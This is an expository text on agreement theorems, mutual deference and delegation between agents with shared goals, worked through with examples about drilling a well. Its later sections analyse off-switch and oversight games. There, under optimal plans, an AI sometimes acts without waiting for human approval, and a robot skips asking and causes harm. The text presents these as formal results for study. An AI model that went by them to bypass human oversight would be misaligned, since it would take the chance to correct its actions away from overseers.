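Two agents with a common prior can therefore each treat the other as an expert only if they never disagree. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this result doesn't require common knowledge, but the expert relation must hold in general, not just on one occasion. In the earlier example where Alice, at 80%, and Bob, at 40%, swapped figures, either they had different priors or at least one was wrong to treat the other as an expert. In the first rock example, neither is an expert for the other about G. With kind 1, Bob's expected gain is −1/3, but the average of the figures he might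 hear from Alice is +1/3.

The philosopher Adam Elga distinguishes an expert from a guru. You adopt an expert's probability as it stands, but you ask a guru what her probability would be given your evidence as well as her own. Two people can treat each other as gurus. Alice asks Bob for his probability of water given her survey, and Bob asks Alice for hers given his survey. If they share a prior, both answers are the probability of water given both surveys, so they have pooled their evidence.

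J. Dmitri Gallow has shown a related limit on deferring to two forecasters at once. Suppose Carol would adopt Alice's figure, X, if she heard only that, would adopt Bob's figure, Y, if she heard only that, and would take a fixed weighted average if she heard both. When she hears only X, she expects the weighted average of X and Y to equal X, so she must expect Y to equal X. Likewise, when she hears only Y, she must expect X to equal Y. By the argument above, X and Y are then always equal, so Carol can't follow this plan with forecasters who sometimes disagree.

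A similar limit applies to handing over decisions in bulk, as under Value, the rule that Dorst and colleagues prefer. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior and, whatever the surveys show, each is content to leave every bet on water in the north to the other. Take a bet that costs t and pays 1 if there is water, and consider the cases in which Alice's probability is below t and Bob's is above it, so that she would decline the bet and he would take it. She is content with his choice, so the bet must be worth at least zero on average over these cases, and he is content with hers, so it must be worth at most zero. The chance of water in these cases is therefore exactly t. But if there are only finitely many states, the same cases qualify at a slightly higher price, and the chance of water can't equal both prices. So there are no such cases, and the same argument rules out cases in which her probability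 is higher than his.

This leaves room for each to prefer the other on a single decision on a single occasion, as they did with the rock.

### Information that nobody could have

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the sure-thing principle in the Cave and Bacharach theorem requires much more than the bloodstain example suggests. Their counterexample, as Bonanno and Nehring retell it, has three suspects, A, B and C, and another rule from police school. A detective who knows who did it indicts that person. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has cleared nobody arrests nobody. Two sets of possible culprits with no suspect in common never lead to the same action, so the rule seems to satisfy the principle trivially.

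Detective Columbo has cleared C and plans to arrest A. Detective Maigret has no clues and plans to arrest nobody. When Columbo announces his plan, Maigret can infer that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but any of the three suspects could still be guilty. Maigret still plans to arrest nobody, so the two detectives openly disagree while following the same rule.

The same thing can happen with delegation. Suppose the rock is clay, granite or basalt, with equal probability. If it is clay, Alice would serve 300 more people than Bob would. If it is granite or basalt, Bob would serve 200 more than Alice. Alice has no survey. Bob ran a test that rules out one of the two wrong kinds, chosen at random, and it ruled out basalt. Bob weighs clay and granite equally, calculates the expected gain from choosing himself over Alice as (−300 + 200)/2 = −50 people, and names Alice. Alice weighs all three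 equally, calculates the same gain as (−300 + 200 + 200)/3 ≈ 33, and names Bob.

Alice and Bob each announce that the other should decide. Alice infers that Bob has ruled out granite or basalt, since he would have named himself if he had ruled out clay. All three kinds are still possible, and if she therefore keeps weighing them equally, she names Bob again. Bob, who has learned nothing, names her again. Their mutual deference is now common knowledge, even though they share a prior and follow the same rule for choosing who decides.

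Alice mistakenly treats the kinds of rock that are still possible as equally likely. If the rock is clay, Bob always names her, but if it is granite or basalt, he names her only half the time. So hearing him name her should raise her probability of clay from 1/3 to 1/2. Her expected gain then falls to −50, and she agrees that she should decide.

In the theorem, a full description of a state must include what Bob's test ruled out. "Bob ruled out granite" and "Bob ruled out basalt" are then non-overlapping sets of states, and Bob names Alice in both. The sure-thing principle requires anyone who knows only that one or the other is true to name Alice too. A rule that depends only on which kinds of rock remain possible violates the principle, although it appeared to satisfy it when the states were just kinds of rock. Columbo and Maigret's rule fails in the same way.

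Moses and Nachum also found that the condition prescribes what Bob does when he knows only that his test ruled out granite or basalt, a situation that can't arise because he always knows which. As Tarbush explains, an agent's cells never overlap, so two of them combined can never be another of that agent's cells. Like-mindedness has a similar defect, because it depends on what Alice would do with exactly Bob's information, and she could have exactly that information only if it were common knowledge between them. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, traces the difficulty to these models' assumption that an agent who doesn't know a fact knows that she doesn't know it. Whenever she lacks one piece of knowledge, she therefore has another that she would otherwise lack, so she is never simply more ignorant in one state than in another.

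The objection matters little for agents who choose whom to name by calculating the full expected gain. The proof uses only the average gain over a set of states, which the common prior gives for any set, whether or not anyone could know exactly that set. The objection is more serious for agents who follow a checklist or a rule of thumb.

Samet's repair compares two agents in the same state instead of one agent in two states. Suppose one detective goes home at five every day, while his colleague sees all the evidence he sees and then works on into the night. If he knows this, and knows whom she would arrest, he should arrest the same person. In general, if you know that someone knows at least as much as you do, and you know their decision, you should make the same decision. In *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, Samet (2022) calls this "follow the knowledgeable" and notes that it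 makes sense only if the two share interests, as two doctors treating the same patient might. He also describes Reflection as a version of it for probabilities. Following the knowledgeable can't lead to circular deference. If Alice and Bob each know at least as much as the other, they know exactly the same things, and the 2010 paper includes a proof that they then make the same decision.

This principle is not enough for an agreement theorem, because it doesn't apply when neither agent knows as much as the other. Samet therefore requires that it would still hold if a third agent joined who never knows more than anyone else. For Alice and Bob, this could be an observer who knows only what is common knowledge between them. If their decisions are common knowledge, the observer knows both decisions and knows that Alice and Bob are each at least as well informed as he is. The principle then requires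 his decision to match both of theirs, so Alice and Bob must have made the same decision.

Tarbush keeps the original principle and adds the missing states to the model. His example is a woman who takes an umbrella when it is very sunny and when it is raining heavily, and who always knows which it is. He adds states in which she knows only that it is one or the other, while everyone else's information stays the same. She never considers these extra states possible, so the principle concerns what she would do if she actually knew less, rather than if she imagined knowing less. Tarbush proves the agreement theorem on that basis.

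Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, give another formulation that avoids the flaw. According to Tarbush, they assume that an agent's decision doesn't depend on what she knows about other people's information. This is a serious limitation for studying delegation, because it excludes anyone who defers only when she knows that the other person is better informed, such as a client who pays for an analyst's advice on that condition.

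## What happens when agents talk, or cannot be sure they were heard

The agreement theorem applies only once both decisions are common knowledge. Alice and Bob usually have to establish this common knowledge by talking, and whether they succeed depends on what they announce, who hears it, and whether the messages arrive.

### Announcing until they agree

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with a common prior will end up assigning the same probability to an event if they repeatedly announce their probabilities and update on what they hear. Liang reports that this takes fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cells in their two partitions.

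Counting cells shows why the number of rounds is limited. Each announcement publicly rules out every cell in which the speaker would have announced something else. If a round rules out no cell, both announcements were already common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they match. Every earlier round rules out at least one cell, and there are only finitely many. The same argument works if Alice and Bob announce who should decide, provided neither is indifferent. In the rock example that took two rounds, Alice and Bob had two cells each.

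In that example, Bob learned something when Alice repeated her announcement. A repeat can be informative even if nobody learned anything from the first round. One of Liang's examples has nine equally likely states. Bob knows which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the true state, and Carly knows which of 1–4, 5–8 and 9 does. The true state is 1, and they take turns announcing their probabilities that it is 3 or 4. Bob announces 1/3 and Carly 1/2, and neither learns anything, because each could have predicted the other's figure. Then Bob announces 1/3 again. If he had seen 4–6, he would have learned from Carly's figure that the state was 4, and he would now be certain. So Carly rules out 4 and lowers her probability to 1/3. An observer who hears Alice and Bob repeat "you decide" to each other therefore can't conclude that they are stuck.

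### Why indifference matters

Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv proved a more general result for groups whose members see only some of the others' choices. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, state it for Bayesian agents who share a payoff function and make the choice with the highest expected payoff in every period. If information can travel from any agent to any other, perhaps through intermediaries, the agents always end up making the same choice, except in cases of indifference. Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille later corrected an error in the proof and extended the result to agents who act strategically.

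The proof relies on imitation. Once Alice has heard Bob's choice, she can copy it, so on average her next choice is at least as good as his last one. If Bob also hears from Alice, directly or through others, his later choices are on average at least as good as hers. Their average payoffs must therefore be equal in the long run. If they still chose differently and Alice ever strictly preferred her own choice, her average would be higher than his, because she could copy him the rest of the time. The averages are equal, so she must think his choice is just as good as hers.

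Mossel and Tamuz also show that if there are V agents and their private information can take M combinations in total, nobody changes their choice after M × V periods.

In this theorem, an agent's payoff depends only on the state and that agent's own choice. The theorem therefore covers Alice's and Bob's opinions about who would decide better, but not whether anyone then decides. Its exception for indifference matters here, because if Alice and Bob are indifferent about who decides, each can keep naming the other until the driller leaves. For many other questions the exception is harmless. If two doctors separately prescribe different drugs that they both think equally good, their patients lose nothing.

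Alice and Bob can both be indifferent even when their two surveys together show that one of them is the better choice. Suppose each survey comes back red or blue, like two independent tosses of a fair coin. If the colours match, Bob would serve 100 more people than Alice, and if they differ, Alice would serve 100 more than Bob. Whatever colour Alice sees, she thinks a match is 50% likely, so her expected gain from letting Bob decide is zero, and the same is true for Bob. Announcing "I'm indifferent" reveals nothing about the surveys, because each would have announced it with either colour. If both follow the rule "if it's a tie, let the other person choose", they will stall however often they repeat the announcement. They could settle the question by having Alice tell Bob the colour of her survey.

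Mossel and Tamuz use the same structure to show that agents can agree on a probability without pooling what they know. They also prove that on a yes-or-no question, if the agents' private signals are independent given the true answer, any probability the agents agree on is the one they would have reached by sharing everything. The two surveys don't meet this condition, because if they match, Alice's colour determines Bob's. So when announcements of who should decide end in a tie, Alice and Bob should start exchanging evidence.

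### Messages that travel one way

Gale and Kariv's result holds even if messages only travel one way round a circle, because each agent can imitate the one it hears from. The result can fail for agents who obey the sure-thing principle without maximising an expected payoff. In a counterexample that Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki published in 1990, like-minded agents pass messages round a circle and never agree.

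*Learning to Agree under Pseudo-Reciprocity* (Sugiura, 2026) gives a construction that can be turned into a case of circular delegation. Alice reports to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Alice. Each runs a test that comes out positive or negative, and sees both their own result and that of the person who reports to them. Anyone whose own test is positive names the next person in the circle to decide, while anyone whose own test is negative leaves the choice to the driller.

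Suppose all three tests are positive. Alice tells Bob that he should decide, Bob tells Carol that she should, and Carol tells Alice that she should. Each message reveals only that the sender's test was positive, which the receiver already knew. Nobody learns anything, so they send the same messages in every later round.

Alice, Bob and Carol are like-minded because each has seen a different pair of results, so one shared rule can prescribe a different name for each pair. Sugiura proves that such a rule can be extended to every other body of information without violating the sure-thing principle. The extension gives each remaining body of information its own decision, which makes the rule artificial. If the three had a common prior and chose a name by expected payoff, then by Gale and Kariv's result they could keep disagreeing only if they were indifferent.

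Sugiura's main theorem shows that the networks that guarantee agreement for every rule satisfying the sure-thing principle are exactly the *pseudo-reciprocal* ones. A connected network is pseudo-reciprocal if repeated mergers put every agent in one group. Two agents who can send messages to each other merge into a group, which keeps all its members' links to outsiders. Any two groups, or a group and an agent, also merge if they have links in both directions. This continues until no more mergers are possible, and the order of mergers doesn't affect the result.

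A one-way circle of three or more fails because it has no two-way link to start the merging. In a circle of three, if Bob can also report back to Alice, the two merge. The pair then sends messages to Carol and receives them from her, so she merges with them too. In a circle of four, one link back is not enough, because the pair can send to the third person and hear from the fourth but has no two-way link with either.

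Earlier results guaranteed agreement when every link ran in both directions. Sugiura shows that a single two-way link can be enough for agreement in a group of any size, if the one-way links are in the right places. A group of n agents needs at least 2(n − 1) links, the same minimum as when all links run both ways. For two agents, the only condition is that each can send messages to the other.

### Handing over by unreliable message

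So far every message has arrived. Now suppose Alice thinks Bob should choose the site and sends him the note "you decide". Bob acts only if he receives it, and a tenth of notes go missing, so a tenth of the time nobody acts.

Alice could ask Bob to acknowledge the note, and take the decision back if she hears nothing. This removes the risk that nobody acts. But if acknowledgements also go missing a tenth of the time, there is a 9% chance that Bob receives the note but his reply doesn't reach Alice, in which case both act. The table compares this with other procedures, assuming that messages go missing independently.

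| Procedure | What can go wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One note, no acknowledgement | Nobody acts | 10% |
| One note, and Alice acts if she gets no acknowledgement | Both act | 9% |
| As above, but Bob waits for Alice to confirm that she got his acknowledgement | Nobody acts | 8.1% |
| Three copies of the note, no acknowledgement | Nobody acts | 0.1% |
| Three copies, and Alice acts if she gets no acknowledgement of any | Both act | 0.6% |

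Each further confirmation only moves the risk to the last message in the chain, so the type of failure alternates and the probability of failure falls by a tenth each time. Sending copies of the same message works much better, since Bob needs to receive only one of them. But if the messages fail together, as when a cable breaks, extra copies don't help.

The deadline determines how many copies Alice has time to send. If she has time for only one, she should take the decision back when she hears nothing, because a 9% risk of a clash is better than a 10% risk of no well, even if the two outcomes are equally bad. If she has time for three, she should leave the decision with Bob unless a clash is less than about a sixth as bad as having no well. A reply is useless if it arrives after Alice has acted, so she must also decide how long to wait.

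No finite exchange of messages can remove the risk entirely under a plan where Bob decides if every message arrives and Alice decides if none does. If only the last message goes missing, its sender can't tell and so behaves as if it had arrived. The other must also behave as if it had arrived, or else both or neither would decide. The same argument applies if the message before that also goes missing, along with everything sent after it. Repeating the argument leads to the case where no message arrives and Bob still decides, which contradicts the plan. Alice and Bob can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that Alice will always decide, but then messages can't change who decides.

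Computer scientists know this argument from the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills want to attack together, and either would be defeated alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If they must attack when every messenger gets through and stay put when none does, no finite exchange of messages can guarantee that they act together. Sharing a goal doesn't help, because the difficulty is in what each general knows about the other.

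### Acknowledging every acknowledgement

In the handover, each confirmation makes failure less likely, but Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game shows that confirmations can also stop people from acting. The game resembles the job that needs two signatures. Suppose the site is probably not ready for drilling, and Alice finds out whether it is. If it is ready, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, and the two computers confirm every message they receive until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability ε. Alice and Bob see only how many messages their own computers have sent.

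If the site is ready and both sign, each gains M. Anyone who signs alone loses L, which is more than M. Someone who doesn't sign loses nothing, and if the site isn't ready, both do best by not signing. Liang gives the proof that there is only one equilibrium in which Alice doesn't sign when the site isn't ready. In that equilibrium, neither ever signs, no matter how many messages get through.

The proof starts with the smallest number of messages and works up. If Bob has received nothing, the site probably isn't ready, so he doesn't sign. Suppose Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, with probability ε, or Bob's reply was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is more likely, and if ε is 0.1, she thinks it 52.6% likely that Bob has received nothing and won't sign. Since L is greater than M, signing would lose her money on average, so she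 doesn't sign. Bob can reason in the same way if he has received one message and no reply to his own, and the same argument applies to every higher number of messages.

In Rubinstein's game, whoever signs alone bears the loss and the other escapes it, so the payoffs are not quite common. Suppose instead that both lose L if exactly one signs, so not signing is no longer safe. As before, Alice has sent one message and heard nothing. Suppose Bob signs if he has received at least one. If Alice signs, her expected payoff is 0.474M − 0.526L. If she doesn't, it is −0.474L, because Bob may be signing alone. She should therefore sign if L is less than 9M, or in general if L is less than M(1 − ε)/ε.

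So if L is below that limit, there is an equilibrium in which Alice signs whenever the site is ready and Bob signs whenever he has heard from her. They fail to coordinate only when the first message goes missing. Neither ever signing is also an equilibrium, so they could still get stuck there, but Rubinstein's argument that they must does not apply when they have common payoffs.

### Almost common knowledge

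Alice and Bob get close to common knowledge in one sense when many e-mails arrive, because they then have a long chain of "she knows that he knows". Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed another sense of closeness in 1989. Someone *p-believes* a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. The fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

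Liang describes an equivalent test that avoids the endless list. A fact is common p-belief if some event E has happened and, whenever E happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened and also p-believes the fact.

This test shows what is wrong with the automatic replies. Suppose first that Alice's computer sends Bob one message, with no replies. Let E be the event that the site is ready and the message has arrived. When E happens, Bob is certain of it and Alice thinks it is 90% likely, so it is common 0.9-belief that the site is ready.

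With the automatic replies restored, each reply that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but a missing reply gives the sender a reason for doubt. Any candidate for E must begin at some point in the chain of messages. At that point, one person has sent a message and heard nothing back, and so thinks it more likely that the chain stopped just short of E. With ε = 0.1, that person gives E a probability of at most 0.474. So for any p above 0.474, it is never common p-belief that the site is ready, however many messages arrive.

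Even with Rubinstein's original payoffs, Alice and Bob can coordinate after a single message if replies are turned off and neither expects one. If L is 2M and not signing has a payoff of zero when the site is ready, Alice should sign if she is at least two-thirds confident that Bob will. A 90% chance meets that threshold, but 47.4% is too low.

### Starting from different priors

All the agreement results above need either a common prior or a shared rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much agents must communicate to agree when their priors differ. Each of N agents, who may be people or AI systems, estimates a score between 0 and 1 for each of M questions. The score depends on which of D possible states is true. The agents count as agreeing if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their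 estimates are within ε of each other. The *prior distance*, ν, measures how much two agents' priors would have to change in total to become the same.

Nayebi proves that, for some scores and priors, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

MN² log(1/ε)

The communication required can be small for two agents with one question, but it grows with the number of questions and with the square of the number of agents. A stricter lower bound, proportional to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), applies to methods in which agents first find a common prior and no single bit carries too much evidence. With these methods, agents must communicate more when their priors are further apart or there are more states.

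There is also an upper bound on the number of messages, which grows in proportion to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The same bound holds if the agents can announce only whether their estimates are high, medium or low. But it assumes that they can do any calculation instantly. If they must instead estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's bound on the time needed is exponential in D. The bound is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe even for two agents who share a prior and tolerate errors of 1/2, if an observer must have trouble telling them from perfect reasoners. This is only an upper bound for one particular method, so agents might need much less time. However, Nayebi also proves that methods of this type sometimes need exponentially many samples to find a rare state on which the agents' priors differ.

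The upper bound probably does not cover every case of mutual deference. In Nayebi's algorithm, agents exchange estimates until some common prior could account for all their beliefs, and then reason from that prior. The proof relies on the claim that agents who still disagree will eventually receive a message that surprises them and narrows down the states they think possible. When Alice and Bob each thought the other was the better judge only because their priors differed, neither could learn anything from the other's announcements, so it is unclear how a message could surprise either of them.

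Approximate agreement may also fail to settle who decides. Suppose Alice estimates that letting Bob decide would raise their score by 0.01, and Bob estimates that it would lower it by 0.01. They agree to within 0.02, yet each names the other. Their choices would be almost equally good, but if they stall, they lose the whole value of the well. They need an exact rule for near-ties that both will apply the same way despite small errors in their estimates.

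### Doubting that the objective is shared

Agents can have the same utility function without being sure that they do. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of the charity's money, and each could serve 150 people with the other's half but only 100 with their own. Each thinks it 60% likely that the other shares their objective, and expects the other to help nobody if they don't. Alice expects her half to serve 90 people if she passes it to Bob and 100 if she keeps it, so she keeps it. Bob keeps his half for the same reason. Because they do in fact share the objective, they could have served 300 people by swapping halves, but they serve only 200.

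From Alice's and Bob's points of view, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. If both pass their money on, Alice expects 150 people to benefit from Bob's half and 90 from hers, a total of 240. If both keep it, she expects 100 to benefit from her half and 60 from his, a total of 160.

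Agents with the same utility function have no reason to lie to each other, so they could tell each other what they want. But Alice would need more than Bob's word that he shares her utility function, because an agent with different aims could say the same thing. Bob's record would be better evidence, and if they are copies of a program, they might be able to inspect each other's code.

Citizens who all hate a dictator but fail to overthrow him don't have common payoffs, because most would prefer someone else to take the risks. Their failure is therefore not a real example of distrust between agents with shared values. Citizens who cared only about removing the dictator could still fail, as in the e-mail game, if each doubted that enough of the others would act.

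Such doubts make mutual deference less likely when one agent can act alone. Suppose letting Bob decide would get water to 50 more people if he shares Alice's objective, and to 450 fewer if he doesn't. Alice should hand over the decision only if she is more than 90% sure of him. If both agents are too unsure to defer, both will act and they will clash. But when a job needs both signatures, doubt can cause a stall. Alice may be certain that Bob shares her objective and still not sign, because she thinks he is unsure of her and will ignore her message that the site is ready.

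## Deferring when the other may know more

Alice is more willing to hand Bob the decision if she doubts her own knowledge, but less willing if she doubts his aims. If she trusts his aims, a natural rule is to decide when she is informed and otherwise defer to him. But if Bob follows the same rule, both can defer at once when neither is informed.

### Passing it on when unsure

Suppose the driller writes to Alice first. If her survey gives her enough information, she names a site. Otherwise she forwards the letter to Bob, who follows the same rule. Each has an independent 70% chance of being informed. An informed person picks the better site 90% of the time and an uninformed person 60% of the time. For simplicity, a well at the better site scores 1, and a wrong site or a stall scores 0.

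Alice and Bob are both uninformed 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and the letter then goes back and forth until the deadline. In the other 91% of cases an informed person decides, so the rule scores 0.91 × 0.9 = 0.819. If Bob must decide whenever Alice forwards the letter, he guesses in the 9% of cases that would have stalled and is right 60% of the time. This adds 0.054, for a score of 0.873.

Without that requirement, consulting Bob has little benefit, because Alice would score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 by deciding every time, whether or not she is informed. The table shows how the comparison changes if Alice and Bob are informed less often, or if they are always both informed or both uninformed.

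| Chance of being informed | Alice always decides | Pass it on if unsure | Pass it on, but Bob must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% each, independently | 0.81 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| 50% each, independently | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| 70%, both or neither | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Let p be the chance that a person is informed, h an informed person's accuracy and l an uninformed person's accuracy. If the two people are informed independently, passing the letter back and forth works better than leaving everything to Alice only if ph > l. Copies of one program that read the same survey belong in the bottom row, where deferring can only do harm.

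Bob shouldn't need to be told to stop sending the letter back. Alice forwards it only when she is uninformed, so if he knows her rule, he can infer that she would be guessing too. He should then guess himself, since his guess is as good as hers and guessing is better than leaving the letter unanswered. They get stuck only if he applies the rule without considering why Alice forwarded the letter. If both had to answer at the same moment, he couldn't make this inference in time.

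### What a handover reveals

The recipient can sometimes infer a lot. In *Delegation as a signal*, Franaszek (2021) studies a manager and an expert with the same utility function. The expert knows the quality of a project, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows the standard the project has to meet, t, but can't put it into words. Accepting the project is worth x − t to both of them, and rejecting it is worth 0. For a fee of 1/36, the manager can find out whether x is above or below 1/2. He then either makes the decision himself or hands it to the expert.

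In one of Franaszek's examples, all standards are equally likely, and managers whose standard lies between 1/4 and 3/4 pay the fee. A manager whose standard is close to 1/2 follows what he learns. He delegates if his standard is between 1/4 and 5/12 and he learns that the project is in the lower half, or if his standard is between 7/12 and 3/4 and he learns that the project is in the upper half.

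If the expert receives a project of quality 0.4, she knows that the manager learned it was in the lower half and still didn't reject it. His standard must therefore be low, about 1/3 on average, so she accepts. If the quality is 0.6, she infers that his standard is about 2/3 and rejects. She is right to accept the worse project and reject the better one, because the two handovers imply different standards. The decision changes hands only once in this model, so the expert can't hand it back.

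### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

Alice and Bob were each either informed or uninformed, but more often each agent knows something that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for a human and an AI assistant with common payoffs. It builds on a 2017 game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human knows everything the AI knows and also how much she values a proposed action. In that earlier game, the AI can always leave the decision to her, because she will allow the action exactly when it does more good than harm.

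In the new game, neither player necessarily knows the true state of the world, S. The game has one round:

1. The human and the AI each receive a private observation, which depends on S.
2. The AI takes the action, switches itself off, or waits for the human.
3. If the AI waits, the human answers ON, which lets the action go ahead, or OFF, which stops it.
4. Both receive u_a(S) if the action went ahead and u_o(S) if it didn't.

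Asking the human carries no penalty, and the structure of the game is common knowledge. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of plans, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

In the paper's main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

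| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should answer OFF on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and ON on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI never waits, its expected payoff is at most 1/2, because it gains from running legacy code but gains nothing on average from modern code.

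The human and the AI do best when the AI runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code. The human's answers stay the same, but the legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where she would have stopped it. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, compared with 2 for someone who knew both the version and the type of code. So under the best plan, neither of them has sole power to decide, and the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

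### When one agent knows everything the other knows

Giving one agent sole power to decide works when that agent's information contains the other's. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what the human has observed. They prove that, in this case, the AI always waits in at least one optimal pair of plans. If the human's observation is redundant instead, the AI never waits in at least one optimal pair. The better-informed agent doesn't need to know the whole state.

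The proof is easiest to follow when one agent knows exactly what the other has observed. If the AI knows the human's observation, it can work out how she would answer under any optimal pair of plans, and then take the action or switch itself off to get the same result. If the human knows the AI's observation, the AI can wait every time, and she can choose her answer to get the result those plans would have produced. In both cases, one agent can make the decision alone without making the result worse.

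This theorem is about differences in information rather than skill. When Alice knew more about the rock but Bob was better at reading the samples, his skill gave her good reason to let him decide. Garber and colleagues' game leaves out that kind of reason, because the action has the same payoff whoever approves it.

### How more information changes deference

The AI does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file example, which has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

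| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she should answer OFF for 1 and ON for 2. The AI then does best by always waiting, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can also answer ON for version 1.1, which gains 3 with code B but loses 2 with code A. Only the AI can see which code it is, and it now does better to run code A without asking, because waiting would stop that code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 1.1, where it does harm. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI still waited every time.

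Making the AI less informed can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs asks the programmer when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish some from many, it asks only when there are few.

Although more information can change how the players defer, Garber and colleagues show that giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of plans. More communication never lowers it either, because players can ignore messages they don't need. If either player can send everything they have observed, the other can decide alone. In the first file example, one message giving the type of code would let the human earn the full payoff of 2 by herself.

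A limited ability to communicate has less predictable effects. In one of the paper's games, the AI has three possible observations. With no way to communicate, it always defers. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to distinguish two of the observations and acts alone on the third. With three messages, it again defers on every observation. Garber and colleagues can make the AI defer as rarely as they like in the two-message case by making the third observation common enough.

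All this assumes that the players find the best pair of plans, which Garber and colleagues show is computationally hard in general. They also consider a human who never asks why the AI is waiting. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, because the AI can no longer rely on her to interpret its silence or its questions correctly. Nobody knows how common such cases are outside constructed examples.

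### Why authority cannot circulate in this game

The human can answer only ON or OFF, and either answer ends the game. OFF is a decision against the action, so it isn't a stall, even when a stall would have the same payoff. A loop could appear only if the human could also answer "you decide", the AI could respond by waiting again, and neither ever had to choose.

Even then, the best pair of plans would avoid the loop, since the players could leave the new answer unused. In the first file example, endless passing would not be an equilibrium if a stall were worth 0, because an AI with legacy code would gain 1 on average by running it, and a human on version 2.0 would gain 2 by answering ON. To get stuck, the players would need to follow a fixed rule such as "pass it on if unsure", or each wrongly expect the other to decide.

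In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) add a third answer to a repeated version of the original off-switch game. The human can say "wait", which rejects a proposal but leaves the AI on to make another. This keeps the question open without giving the AI authority to settle it. Their game has a fixed number of rounds, so it always ends, but it can end without a decision if the human says "wait" every time. They also consider cases where asking carries a penalty, as with a household robot that checks before picking up each mug. The AI then sometimes acts without asking. Similarly, a penalty for every handover should discourage Alice and Bob from passing a letter back and forth.

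A default can also prevent a stall. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses between "play" and "ask" while a human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The human takes control only if the AI asks and she oversees. If the AI asks and she trusts, each has left the decision to the other, and the AI's proposed action goes ahead by default.

The default guarantees a decision, but not necessarily a good one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot can see whether the shelf is sound, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of a fault. On average the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she will trust the robot if she doesn't consider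 why it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the robot sees a fault but expects her to trust it anyway, it therefore goes ahead without asking, and the shelf comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a fault, it asks, she stops it, and they lose 100 instead of 840.

### When acting alone makes things worse

In the act-or-defer game, any well was better than none, so the solution to a stall was for somebody to act. This no longer holds if acting can do harm. Suppose drilling might let salt water into the village's existing wells, and either Alice or Bob can order it. If each orders drilling whenever their own estimate of the benefit is positive, they will drill too often.

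Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as a general problem for well-meaning agents. Each of N agents estimates the value of a project as V* + d, where V* is the true value and d is a random error. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic one determines what happens. The chance that somebody acts is

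1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

where F(−V*) is the probability that an agent's error is too small to make the estimate positive. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, one agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With two agents, the chance that at least one does so is 29%, and with four it is about 50%. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have brought them in, and it took only one landowner who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

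Under the *principle of conformity*, agents in this position should become less likely to act alone, enough to remove the excess. They could start by pooling their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act, and people often still disagree afterwards.

They can also correct for the problem without talking. Alice's order matters only if Bob doesn't give one, so she should judge the project's value assuming that he won't. Suppose the true values of such projects also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bostrom and colleagues find that two agents should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. At an estimate of 0.54, Alice would expect the project to be worth 0.27 if she knew nothing about Bob's estimate, but 0 if she took into account that his was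 below 0.54.

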